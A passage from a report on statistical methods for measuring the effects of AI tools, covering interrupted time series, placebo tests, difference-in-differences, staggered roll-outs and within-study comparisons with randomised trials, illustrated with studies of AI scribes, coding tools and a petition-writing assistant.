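A month with slow calls usually follows another slow month, because the causes, such as a backlog or a staff shortage, last for more than a few weeks. This similarity between neighbouring months is called autocorrelation. Ordinary regression treats the months as independent, so it overstates how much evidence they provide. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the average of a long series is about as precise as the average of a third as many independent months, and its confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary formula gives.

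Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series with known effects and analysed them with six methods. None of the methods gave biased estimates of the jump or the change in slope, but most produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. For ordinary regression, this undercoverage was worse in longer series when autocorrelation was present. The methods that try to correct for autocorrelation underestimated it, especially in short series.

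Analysts often run the Durbin–Watson test, a standard check for autocorrelation, and use ordinary regression if it finds none. In the simulations, the test was unreliable for series of realistic length, detecting a mild autocorrelation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 points. Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary regression for series with fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood for longer ones, but caution that confidence intervals will generally still be too narrow.

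The choice of method can change the conclusion. Turner and colleagues used six methods to reanalyse a hospital's infection rates before and after it began cleaning rooms with bleach. The methods gave similar estimates of the immediate fall, from 0.37 to 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days. But the p-values, which measure how surprising such a fall would be if the cleaning had no effect, ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, so some methods gave a significant result and others did not. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) applied the same six methods to 190 published series. Depending on which two methods they compared, the two disagreed on significance in 4% to 25% of series. An analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

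### How many points

The usual advice is to have 12 points on each side of the go-live date so that seasonal variation can be assessed. Wagner and colleagues repeat this advice but note that it does not come from a calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. As the call-centre example shows, 12 monthly points on each side may be too few even to assess seasonal variation.

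Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, used simulation to estimate the power to detect a jump. Series with 10 points in total gave unreliable estimates. With 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a jump had to equal 30% of the starting level to have an 80% chance of detection, and with 50 points it still had to equal 25%. The random shocks in these series had a standard deviation of 10% of the starting level, and an analyst could detect smaller jumps in steadier series.

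Linden also considers a small medical practice that is about to introduce an AI transcription tool and expects its weekly billing to grow gradually as a result. The practice would need 34 weeks of data, half of them with the tool, for an 80% chance of detecting the growth it expects, and 39 weeks for a 90% chance. If it decided after two months, it would very likely miss a real effect.

There is no agreed minimum number of time points. According to *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, few published studies of this kind discuss their power. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* disputes that many points are always necessary, though it accepts that the design becomes difficult with several interventions or curved effects. A longer history isn't always better, because old data can give a false picture of the current trend if the trend has changed,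 as Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out. Trends changed in many organisations during the pandemic.

For a seasonal outcome, monthly records from two years before go-live to one year after seem a sensible target. An AI tool may change several times within that last year, so the analyst may have to use fewer months after go-live and accept a wider interval.

### A second change in the series

Other changes often happen during a study, and an analyst can deal with some of them by adding terms to the equation. Wagner and colleagues give each interruption its own jump and its own change in slope:

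Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after first + b3 × time since first + b4 × after second + b5 × time since second

Eleven months after introducing its cap, New Hampshire replaced it with a charge of one dollar per prescription. Prescriptions rose again, to about 4.7 per patient by the end of the records. This strengthens the case that the cap caused the original fall, because any other cause would have had to begin and end in the same months as the cap. A council could gain similar evidence by switching off its assistant for a few weeks, unless staff had learned enough from it to keep working in the new way.

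*Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* uses the same equation for chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou. The two interruptions are a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and the start of pandemic restrictions in January 2020. Without separate terms for the restrictions, the vaccine's estimated effect would have included part of the effect of the restrictions.

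Adding terms is harder when the two changes are close together. Suppose the call centre got new phone software in November and the assistant in March. If the analyst allows the software to change the slope, the trend projected beyond March rests on only four months of data. If the analyst allows the software to cause only a jump, the projection can use the whole year, but it assumes that the software did not alter the trend.

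Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, propose a way to avoid assuming a single shape for the effect of an outside event. They wanted to estimate the effect of Texas's 2021 abortion ban on recorded pregnancies, but the pandemic had disrupted the same records from 2020. They fitted models with 14 versions of the pandemic's effect, including no effect, a lasting step, a temporary slope and a pattern that followed the number of cases. They then combined the models, giving more weight to those that better predicted the later months of the period before the ban.

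As Stockton and colleagues acknowledge, this approach works only for a change that comes before the one under study. If the call centre had introduced its phone software and the assistant on the same morning, b2 would measure their combined effect, whatever terms the analyst added.

### A bad spell before go-live

Adjusting for the trend can also make a before-and-after comparison worse. Suppose the assistant has no effect on call length. Calls usually take 11 minutes, with no trend, but a staff shortage raises this to 12 minutes for the last three months before go-live. The shortage ends just as the assistant is introduced, and calls take 11 minutes again for the next year.

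The average for the first year is 11.25 minutes, so the simple comparison shows a false saving of 0.25 minutes. Because of the three bad months, the regression fits an upward trend of about 0.09 minutes a month and projects it forward. The projection averages 12.38 minutes over the second year, which gives a false saving of 1.38 minutes, more than five times as large. By the last month, the false saving reaches 1.9 minutes.

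Ashenfelter's dip, the fall in earnings just before people enrol in job training, has the same effect on the projection. It is one reason to take seriously a test, reported by Baicker and Svoronos, in which this method gave an estimate in the wrong direction on Oregon health-insurance data.

The analyst can leave out the bad months if the reason for excluding them does not depend on the result. Wagner and colleagues excluded the last month before New Hampshire's cap, when prescriptions rose to 6.2 per patient in anticipation of the limit.

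### Testing dates when nothing happened

Nobody can test the projection itself, but an analyst can test whether the same method produces effects where there are none. In a placebo test, the analyst takes only the records from before the real go-live date, pretends the tool arrived at some earlier point and runs the same model. The estimate should be close to zero. If the call centre's model estimates a drop of 0.3 minutes in a month when the council introduced nothing, the drop of 0.3 minutes at the real go-live date is weak evidence that the assistant had an effect.

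As a placebo test, *Female homicides in Brazil before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* moved the start of the pandemic to September 2019, about six months before the first confirmed case, and would have counted a non-significant result as a pass. That standard is too lenient for a short series, in which a large false effect can easily fail to reach significance. Comparing the size of the placebo estimate with that of the real one is better. The analyst should also drop the months after the real start date. Otherwise, the placebo "after" period includes any real effect, which can make the test fail for the wrong reason.

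Testing a placebo date in the same season of an earlier year can reveal a seasonal pattern. *The Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Digital Health–Seeking Behavior* examined the rise in Google searches for online healthcare in March 2020 and repeated the analysis for March 2018. Searches for some terms also shifted in March 2018, but mostly downwards. The seasonal pattern therefore could not explain most of the 2020 rise and may have hidden part of it.

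A second check is to search for the date at which the series changed most sharply. The analyst fits the model with every possible break date and finds the one that leaves the smallest errors. If the best date for the call centre is in December, three months before the assistant arrived, the analyst should find out what happened in December. Testing only the expected date is less informative. In the Google study, tests for a break in the week of 8 March 2020 and in the following week were both highly significant. A search over all dates, using a procedure by the economists Bai and Perron, selected the week of 8 March.

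In a search for the break date, a jump as small as 0.3 minutes is hard to locate among noisy months, and gradual uptake of an AI tool can put the sharpest change well after the go-live date. A break in the go-live month also gives no evidence about which of that month's changes caused it.

The third check needs no model. The analyst repeats the simple comparison on earlier pairs of periods to see how much the outcome usually changes. At the council's IT help desk, average closing time fell by 6 minutes between January–February and March–April. Three earlier years of tickets would give 18 two-month periods, and therefore 17 changes from one period to the next. If three of those changes were falls of 6 minutes or more, a fall of that size happens about one time in six without any tool. If the changes ranged from a 3-minute fall to a 2-minute rise, ordinary variation would be a poor explanation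 for the 6-minute fall. The council could also use the average change, say −2 minutes, as an estimate of its drift. The changes between January–February and March–April in earlier years are the most comparable because they share a season, but three years provide only three of them.

All three checks use dates other than the go-live date, so none of them would detect a reorganisation that began on the same day as the tool.

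### Timestamps where nothing happened

Placebo dates are most useful when they resemble the real date. Iannelli (2026) tested this on a much shorter timescale in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*. Companies want to know whether a chatbot's answer leads people to search the web. The usual study counts searches after the answer, but someone planning a trip may ask the chatbot a question during a busy stretch of browsing and would have searched anyway.

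The data came from a panel of people who had agreed to let a company record their browsing, Google searches and chatbot use. The study covered AI answers that came after at least five page views in the previous half hour and no other AI answer in the previous hour. For each answer, Iannelli chose moments when the same person was browsing at a similar rate at a similar time of day but received no answer. These comparison moments mark no event, so they can't have an effect of their own.

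In the half hour after a real answer, people searched at 4.4 times their ordinary rate, compared with 3.6 times after an inert timestamp, a moment when nothing happened. The excess over the ordinary rate was 3.4 for real answers and 2.6 for inert timestamps, so the inert timestamps reproduced 76% of the apparent effect (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). The result hardly changed when the comparison was with other people who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days.

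A before-and-after comparison of the same answers gave the opposite result. Search activity was even higher in the half hour before an answer than in the half hour after it, so the answers appeared to cut searching by about half. The same comparison around inert timestamps also showed roughly four-fifths of that drop. The apparent effect was a large increase or a large decrease depending on the baseline, and in both cases most of it was present without an AI answer.

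When Iannelli instead compared each answer with moments of similar recent activity, the excess fell from 2.87 searches an hour to 0.79. The remainder might be a real effect, or the matching might have missed something, and Iannelli makes no causal claim about it. The 76% applies only to answers that came during busy browsing, which were 4.5% of all answers in the panel. For answers that followed a quiet half hour, inert timestamps produced no increase.

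Many studies of AI tools, including Quispe and Xu's, start each person's "after" period when that person first uses the tool. Users choose that moment themselves, and it may coincide with another change, such as the start of a new project. A go-live date that a council sets for everyone is less exposed to this problem. Quispe and Xu's invented adoption dates, or placebo dates, could have shown the effect of a new project only if they had fallen in earlier months when the same developers were starting one. A council that bought its assistant because of a backlog could likewise place its placebo dates after earlier backlogs.

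Even well-placed placebo dates can miss the problem. Iannelli simulated data in which the true effect was zero but the timing of events depended on recent activity that the matching ignored. The analysis produced a false increase, and a single placebo test at a realistic sample size was too imprecise to reveal the error. Iannelli also constructed two hypothetical worlds that produce identical logs, one in which chatbot answers cause extra searches and one in which they don't. No check computed from the logs alone can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as random assignment or a good reason to believe that nothing else changed.

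## Adding a group that did not get the tool

Difference-in-differences estimates what would have happened without the tool from the change over the same dates in a group that did not get it, instead of from a projected line. This still requires an assumption, but researchers can test it more rigorously with records from before the go-live date than they can test a projected line.

### Four averages

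Suppose a neighbouring council runs a call centre on the same phone system but without an AI assistant. The table shows average handling times in minutes over the two years of the earlier call-centre example.

| | Year before go-live | Year after go-live | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre with the assistant | 11.35 | 9.85 | −1.50 |
| Neighbouring call centre | 12.05 | 11.10 | −0.95 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.55 |

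In the letters used at the start of the report:

(A − B) − (a − b) = (9.85 − 11.35) − (11.10 − 12.05) = −0.55

The estimated saving is 0.55 minutes a call. Projecting the council's own trend gave only 0.3 minutes, because it assumed that calls would keep getting shorter by 0.1 minutes a month, whereas the neighbour's calls shortened by only about 0.08. The neighbour's calls were longer in both years, but the subtraction removes that gap.

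A regression gives the same answer:

Y = c0 + c1 × group + c2 × after + c3 × group × after

"Group" is 1 for the call centre with the assistant and 0 for the neighbouring centre, and c3 is the estimated effect, −0.55. With many people and months, analysts usually replace "group" with a separate level for each person, which accounts for anything constant about them, such as typing speed. They replace "after" with a separate level for each month, like the period levels in the Wisconsin scribe trial. Economists call these levels fixed effects.

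With only one call centre in each group, an event that affects just one of them, such as a strike, becomes part of the −0.55 estimate. Data from more call centres would reveal the problem, but more calls from the same two would not.

The model that Rotenstein and colleagues used in the five-system scribe study has this form, with a level for each clinician and each month. The estimated savings were 16.0 minutes of documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 minutes of total time in the record system (9.1 to 17.7). Subtracting the published averages instead gives 13 and 26 minutes. The "after" period in those averages starts early, which should dilute the saving. That could explain the lower documentation figure but not the higher figure for total time, so something else probably contributes, perhaps the different mix of hospitals in the two groups.

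These savings are per eight hours of scheduled patient care. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the five systems, calls them "daily" reductions, but many academic clinicians don't see patients for eight hours every day. A clinician with 20 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes of documentation a week. Counting 16 minutes for each of five working days would double that.

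Total time fell by less than documentation time, so clinicians seem to have spent some of the saved minutes on other work in the record system. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, and the interval ran from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5.

### Parallel trends

The assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool is called parallel trends. It has to hold on the scale the analyst uses. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, the study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, takes logarithms of its outcomes, so it assumes that without Cursor those outcomes would have changed by the same percentage in adopting projects as in the others.

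Placebo dates can also cast doubt on this assumption. The analyst estimates an "effect" for each month before go-live, and these estimates should be close to zero. If the council's calls were already getting shorter faster than its neighbour's, the estimates will drift away from zero, and the gap would probably have kept growing after go-live even without the tool.

Checking whether groups followed similar trends before the launch can rule out a comparison group. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied the petition site Change.org, which fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their petitions had not followed similar trends beforehand, so the researchers used Australia as the main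 comparison. Australia still failed the check for one outcome, the number of people writing petitions, so analysts need to repeat the check for every outcome they report.

Passing the check does not prove the assumption. As with a single series, testing earlier dates cannot reveal a change that begins at go-live, such as a reorganisation at the neighbouring call centre.

The check can also be too imprecise to find a problem. Suppose the two councils' earlier trends differ by 0.01 minutes a month, with a confidence interval from 0.04 minutes in the neighbour's favour to 0.06 in the council's. The difference is not significant, so the council passes. But the interval includes a true difference of 0.046 minutes a month in the council's favour, which would add up to 0.55 minutes over the 12 months between the midpoints of the two years and account for the whole estimated saving. An analyst should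 therefore report how large a difference in trend would reduce the estimated saving to zero, and whether the earlier records rule it out.

Published studies vary in how clearly they show that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. In the Cursor study, the estimates from six to two months before adoption were, taken together, not significantly different from zero for any of the five outcomes. The researchers left out the last month because developers may try Cursor before adding its settings to a project. Rotenstein and colleagues write that the "majority" of their pre-adoption intervals included zero. This is weaker support, because if the trends were the same, only about one interval in twenty should exclude zero by chance.

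### Choosing the group

The comparison group's records have to cover the same dates as the tool group's, or subtracting one group's change from the other's will not remove seasonal effects. The records should also come from the same recording system. If the neighbour's phone system counts time on hold and the council's doesn't, the subtraction removes that constant difference, but a software upgrade that partway through the study changes what one system counts would look like an effect of the assistant.

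Rotenstein and colleagues did well on both points. All five health systems used the same record software, which calculated the time measures in the same way, and the clinicians without a scribe came from specialties in which at least one colleague had one. But 5,007 of those 6,772 clinicians worked at Mass General Brigham, where only 7% of the clinicians in the study had a scribe. The model estimates one set of monthly changes for all five systems, so those estimates depend heavily on what happened at Mass General Brigham. The researchers repeated the analysis without that system and concluded that including it had made their estimates more conservative.

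People in the comparison group must also be unaffected by the tool, which is as hard to arrange here as in an experiment. The people most similar to the tool's users often work beside them, so they are also the most likely to be affected. A more distant team is less likely to be affected but also less likely to share the same trend.

The comparison group may use other AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* measures what Cursor adds to ordinary practice, which often includes GitHub Copilot or a chatbot. In 382 of the adopting projects, there were signs that developers may have used another AI tool, and the estimated effects were somewhat stronger in the other 419. In the Change.org study, people in all four countries could paste a chatbot's text into a petition. The researchers found that, before the site's own tool arrived, this was about as common in Australia as in the other three.

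### Reweighting, matching and synthetic controls

Sometimes the available group has a different mix of people from the group that got the tool. Suppose that without an assistant, experienced call-centre staff would cut their average time per call by 0.5 minutes over the year and new staff by 2 minutes. If 80% of the neighbour's staff are experienced, its average falls by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 minutes. If half of the council's staff are experienced, its average would have fallen by 1.25 minutes without the assistant. Weighting the neighbour's new staff to count for half of the total makes its change 1.25 minutes too.

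When there are many characteristics, analysts usually summarise them in a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person or project adopts the tool. They then give more weight to non-adopters with high scores, or match each adopter to non-adopters with similar scores. The Cursor study calculated the score from a project's age and its activity over at least the preceding six months, which distinguishes a growing project from a shrinking one of the same size. It then looked for three matches in the same programming language for each of 806 adopters.

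Reweighting can't correct for anything missing from the records, and in the Chicago scribe study, reweighting on earlier closing times may have introduced regression to the mean. Reweighting also works poorly when few non-adopters resemble the adopters. A common measure of how well the score separates the two groups runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfect separation. The Cursor study reports values of 0.83 to 0.91 as a sign of strong performance, but close matches are scarce when a score separates the groups almost perfectly.

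That happened in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a study of coding agents, which write and submit whole changes to a project's code. The measure reached 0.92 to 0.99. The study compared 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool with 606 matched projects, and 117 projects that already used an AI code editor with only 73 matched projects. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting an agent. Warnings are problems flagged by an automated code checker, and complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow.

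| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The gap in output between the columns is too large to be chance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with AI editors had already made most of the gain. But those projects were also larger and more popular, with a median of 423 stars (users' bookmarks) against 68, and a busy project may take longer to review an agent's work. The comparison therefore does not show whether an agent or an editor is the better tool. Two months before they adopted the agent, the projects with editors already had significantly higher complexity than the matched projects, so part of the 43% may predate the agent.

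Agarwal and colleagues also required every adopting project to have at least ten agent-written pull requests, to ensure that it had used the tool. This selects projects partly by what happened after adoption. A project that tried an agent and then became inactive could be excluded from the adopting group, while a matched project that became inactive stays in the comparison group, which would inflate the estimated gain in output.

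A synthetic control is a weighted mix of several groups without the tool, used as the comparison. Suppose two other call centres averaged 10.85 and 12.10 minutes in the first year. A mix of 60% of the first and 40% of the second averages 11.35, the same as the council's call centre. In practice, software chooses the weights so that the mix tracks the council's monthly averages before the tool arrived. If the same mix averages 10.42 minutes in the second year, the estimated saving is 0.57 minutes. With few months and many possible comparison groups, a mix can fit the past by luck, so a long record from before the tool matters even more than in an ordinary comparison.

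Corpus and colleagues used this method to add New Zealand and India back as part of a mixed comparison group, although neither had been suitable on its own. The results agreed with those from using Australia alone.

### Sites that start on different dates

In a staggered roll-out, the standard regression, with one term for each site and one for each month, compares sites that have just started using the tool both with sites still waiting for it and with sites that already have it. Using sites that already have the tool as controls can badly distort the estimate if the tool's effect changes over time.

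Suppose two offices would both have averaged 12 minutes a call in every period without the assistant. The assistant saves one minute a call in an office's first period with it and three in the second.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 12 | 11 (starts) | 9 |
| South office | 12 | 12 | 11 (starts) |

Between periods 1 and 2, North's calls get one minute shorter and South's do not change, so the comparison correctly gives a saving of one minute. Between periods 2 and 3, South's calls get one minute shorter when it starts using the assistant, but North's get two minutes shorter because its staff are still getting better with it. With North as the control, the assistant appears to have made South's calls a minute longer. The standard regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although the assistant saved an average of 1.67 minutes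 in the periods when an office had it.

Newer estimators do not use a site as a control once it has started using the tool. The method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess estimates the site and month levels only from data without the tool, uses them to predict what each site would have done without it, and subtracts the prediction from the actual figure. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method takes each group of sites that started together, compares its change since just before the start with the change among sites still waiting, and averages the results. Neither method can estimate the effect in period 3 of the example, because both offices have the assistant by then. A council that wants to measure later effects has to keep at least one office waiting.

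Rotenstein and colleagues used the standard regression for their main estimates. Most of their clinicians never got a scribe, so comparisons with earlier starters probably had little effect on those estimates. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method gave similar results, except that it also showed a fall in work outside scheduled hours.

The choice mattered much more in the Cursor study, which estimated the average change after adoption in three ways.

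| Outcome | Standard regression | Borusyak and colleagues | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +82.7% | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Commits | +17.8% | +2.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18.5% | +30.3% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +26.0% | +41.6% | −3.8% (not significant) |

The researchers chose the middle column for their main results. The gains in output came almost entirely in the first two months. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and lines added were three to five times the usual number in the first month. But warnings and complexity stayed higher for the rest of the six months the study tracked. The smaller effect on complexity given earlier in this report, 9%, comes from a separate model in the same paper that also holds a project's size and earlier complexity fixed.

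All three methods show that projects added more code after adopting Cursor. The lasting rise in warnings and complexity is less certain, because it disappears under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The researchers note that this method is noisier because it splits the projects into small groups by start month. But their published standard errors imply 95% intervals for complexity of roughly +28% to +58% in the middle column and −23% to +20% in the last. These don't overlap, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The methods also differ in that the last column adjusts only for a project's characteristics before adoption, while the other two also adjust for later ones, such as its current size, which Cursor may have changed.

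### A launch without a clear date

Change.org tested its AI tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch on 2 October 2023. Corpus and colleagues did not know which users had it then, or how many. The estimated effect on petition style fluctuated during the test because the company was still experimenting with the tool's instructions.

Suppose half of the writers had the tool during the 26 weeks of testing and it added 50 words to a petition. If the researchers had added those weeks to the 65 weeks of "before", the baseline would have been about 7 words too high and the estimate would have fallen to about 43. Adding them to the 11 weeks of "after" would have reduced it to about 32. The researchers avoided both errors by leaving the testing weeks out, but they then had to assume that trends stayed parallel across a gap of half a year, during which people everywhere were getting used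 to chatbots.

After the launch, the median petition was about 54 words (49%) longer than it would otherwise have been. Its language was about one and a half school grades harder, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Raters also judged post-launch petitions better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to +1.3), so there is no evidence that the tool helped petitions find support.

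This evidence is good for the texts, where the changes were large and appeared in every week after the launch. It is weaker for the outcomes, because the whole comparison depends on one country, Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week after the launch. Data from four countries are not enough to tell how much the referendum affected support for petitions there. The synthetic control with New Zealand and India gives some reassurance.

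Corpus and colleagues also looked at people who wrote two petitions. Among those who got the tool between the two, 40.5% of first petitions received a comment but only 35.7% of second ones, a 25% fall in the odds. From that comparison alone, the tool would appear to have caused the fall. But the odds also fell by 17.5% among people who wrote both petitions without it. They attribute the general decline to regression to the mean, but conclude that access to the tool was associated with significantly worse outcomes. The 25% fall was statistically significant and the 17.5% fall was not, but this doesn't show that the two falls differ significantly, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

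### Outcomes the tool cannot affect

A negative control outcome is one that the tool can't change but that the suspected confounder would. Suppose the council's call-centre staff also answer emails and the assistant works only for calls. If growing experience explains shorter calls, staff should get faster at emails too. If only calls get shorter, experience becomes a less likely explanation.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) compared visits with and without an AI scribe over the same 13 months at an emergency department where doctors decided patient by patient whether to use it. Unlike the studies above, it did not measure changes from a baseline. The 100 doctors handled 10,344 visits and used the scribe in 18% of them. Documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds less per visit with the scribe (95% interval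 63.8 to 81.4), after adjustment for each doctor's usual documentation time and for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and area of the department.

Doctors may have used the scribe for easier patients. The patients seen with it were slightly younger and less likely to be in the second most urgent category (6.3% against 10.9%), and doctors saw 30% of them by video, compared with 10% of the others. Preiksaitis and colleagues therefore examined the time doctors spent on orders and messages during the shift, and on messages and chart review after it. They argue that this time should also have fallen if the scribe visits had been easier. The results were largely null or in the opposite direction. Total time in the record system fell by 57 seconds, less than documentation time did, so this also gives no sign of a saving elsewhere.

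Order entry is the most useful of these outcomes because a sicker patient usually needs more tests and drugs. Time spent on messages probably depends little on how complicated the current patient is, so finding no difference there is weak evidence that the patients were similar. None of the four outcomes would identify patients whose care takes ordinary effort but whose story is quick to write down. Preiksaitis and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have anticipated such differences and describe their result as an association.

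They also shuffled the scribe labels at random among each doctor's own visits 200 times and re-estimated the saving, which averaged only 0.8 seconds. They count this as evidence against confounding, but the average would be close to zero even if doctors had kept the scribe for their easiest cases, because shuffling separates the labels from easy patients as well as from actual scribe use. The test shows that the 72.6-second saving is not a chance result, but not what caused it.

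### Why people adopt when they do

All these comparisons of changes remove the effects of stable differences between adopters and others, but not the effects of temporary reasons for adopting. Most adopters in these studies chose when to start using the tool, so such reasons could have affected the results.

The first-month burst in the Cursor study could partly reflect new projects, as Quispe and Xu suspected for adopters of Claude Code, because matching on the previous six months can't account for work that has not begun. Dating adoption from the first commit that touches Cursor's settings files adds to the problem, because every adopting project then has at least one commit in its first month, while a matched project may have none. The effects were weaker but did not disappear when the researchers limited the analysis to months with at least one commit, and then to months with at least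 ten. Agarwal and colleagues date adoption from an agent's first pull request, which raises the same concern about the 111% jump in commits they report for that month.

Adopters also differ from one another in ways that affect the results. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the projects in which an agent was the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without shared instruction files for AI tools and by 27% in projects with them. The instructions may help the agent write simpler code. But teams that write instructions may be more disciplined in general, as the researchers point out, and their code might have stayed simpler with any tool.

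Clinicians' reasons for adopting a tool can also change during a roll-out. In the five-centre scribe study, clinicians joined over more than two years, under rules that ranged from open access to nomination by managers. Early adopters may have been enthusiasts, while later ones may have been struggling with a backlog that would have cleared anyway. Rotenstein and colleagues repeated their analysis using only eventual adopters as the comparison and found similar results. This rules out explanations that depend on a lasting difference between clinicians who want a scribe and those who never do. The timing of adoption could still bias the comparison, because clinicians who will ask for a scribe next spring may not yet have the backlog that will prompt them.

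Randomised start dates would remove this problem, because chance would decide the month each person starts. If people choose for themselves, the council can ask on the sign-up form why they want the assistant now. It can then check whether the saving is as large among people who give a lasting reason as among those who were behind with their work.

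## How the results compare with randomised experiments

Placebo dates and comparison groups can't confirm what would have happened without the tool, but a randomised experiment comes close to showing it. Researchers can therefore do a within-study comparison, in which they take an intervention already tested in an experiment, estimate its effect again with a weaker design, and see how far apart the two estimates are.

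### What counts as agreement

In the usual procedure, which Baicker and Svoronos describe, the researcher keeps the data on the people who got the intervention but replaces the randomised control group with a substitute, such as a projected trend or people from a national survey. Ideally, different people carry out the experimental and non-experimental analyses without seeing each other's results, since an analyst who knows the experimental result can keep adjusting the model until it matches.

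A before-and-after study can be fairly compared with a randomised experiment only if both estimate the same quantity. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* explains that they do not when some participants ignore their assignment, because the standard experimental estimate of a treatment's effect then applies only to those who complied. If a trial measures the effect of access to an AI scribe and a before-and-after study measures the change among enthusiastic users, their results could differ because of the designs or because one measures access and the other measures use.

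Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, point out that choosing a criterion for agreement is a common difficulty. Some researchers check whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test. Suppose an experiment finds that the council's help-desk assistant saves 4 minutes a ticket, and a before-and-after study finds 7.5 minutes, each with a standard error of 1 minute. The intervals run from 2 to 6 and from 5.5 to 9.5, so they overlap. But if the two estimates are independent, the 3.5-minute gap has a standard error of about 1.4 minutes, so it is statistically significant. The noisiest studies also pass the overlap test most easily, because a very wide interval overlaps with almost anything.

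Baicker and Svoronos propose asking whether the gap is statistically significant and whether it is large enough to matter. They judge the second by asking whether people would call a programme a success if it changed the outcome by that much.

| | Gap too small to matter | Gap large enough to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | Concordant | Underpowered |
| Statistically significant | Compatible | Discordant |

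In the help-desk example, a gap of 3.5 minutes is nearly as large as the real saving, so the two designs are discordant.

Other researchers set a fixed tolerance in standard deviations. *Extending the Reach of the Common Cause Design Using Meta-Analytic Methods* (Thompson, Yeaton and colleagues, 2024) mentions tolerances of 0.30 and 0.10. If ticket times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, these are 6 minutes and 2 minutes. With the 6-minute tolerance, a study that found no saving would "agree" with an experiment that found a saving of 4 minutes.

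### Plain before-and-after comparisons

The longest record of such comparisons comes from medicine. A trial with historical controls compares patients who get a new treatment with earlier patients who didn't, so it is a before-and-after study with different patients in each period. Sacks and colleagues (1982) compared trials of the same treatments that used either randomised or historical controls. According to Altman, the trials with historical controls consistently gave more favourable results. Because these were different trials, differences in patients or hospitals may explain some of the gap.

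*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) covers 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks. Death rates differed significantly between treated and control patients in 8.8% of the papers in which the randomisation was properly concealed from the doctors, 24.4% of those in which it may not have been concealed, and 58.1% of those with non-randomised controls. Unless the non-randomised studies tested far more powerful treatments, most of the differences they reported came from how researchers chose the patients.

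The same thing happened with clot-dissolving drugs for cardiac arrest. *Uncontrolled before-after studies* cites an encouraging before-and-after result from 2001 and a randomised trial from 2008 that contradicted it, so the mistaken result went uncorrected for seven years.

Thompson and colleagues made a more direct test by dropping the control groups from collections of controlled studies and comparing the remaining before-and-after changes with the original results. One collection covered cupping, a treatment that applies suction cups to painful areas of the body, and another covered coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the results from randomised studies, in standard deviations.

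| Outcome | Before-and-after change alone | Change minus control group's change |
|---|---|---|
| Pain after cupping | −1.73 | −1.57 |
| SAT maths score after coaching | +0.36 | +0.19 |
| SAT verbal score after coaching | +0.18 | +0.11 |

Dropping the control group nearly doubled the apparent effect of coaching on maths scores but increased the apparent effect of cupping by only 10%, even though the absolute errors were almost the same (0.17 and 0.16). A bias of this size can account for much of a small measured effect but little of a large one. On the help desk, it would be about 3 minutes, compared with a real saving of 4 minutes.

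The coaching figures are probably the better guide to drift, because many control patients in the cupping trials received another treatment, such as heat packs or painkillers. Some of the gap for cupping is therefore the benefit of those treatments. Thompson and colleagues conclude that policymakers would usually have reached the same decision from either design. That holds when the decision depends on the direction of the effect, but a school deciding whether coaching was worth its price would have needed to know the size of the effect.

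### Nine interventions in health facilities

*Evaluating health system interventions* (Fretheim, 2025) describes a Norwegian trial on prescribing for high blood pressure whose results had become less useful by the time they appeared. The delay raised the question of whether a quicker design would have given the same answer. An interrupted time series using only the practices that had received the intervention gave an effect of 12%, compared with 9% in the trial. The 12% estimate was within the trial's confidence interval but a third larger than the trial's own estimate.

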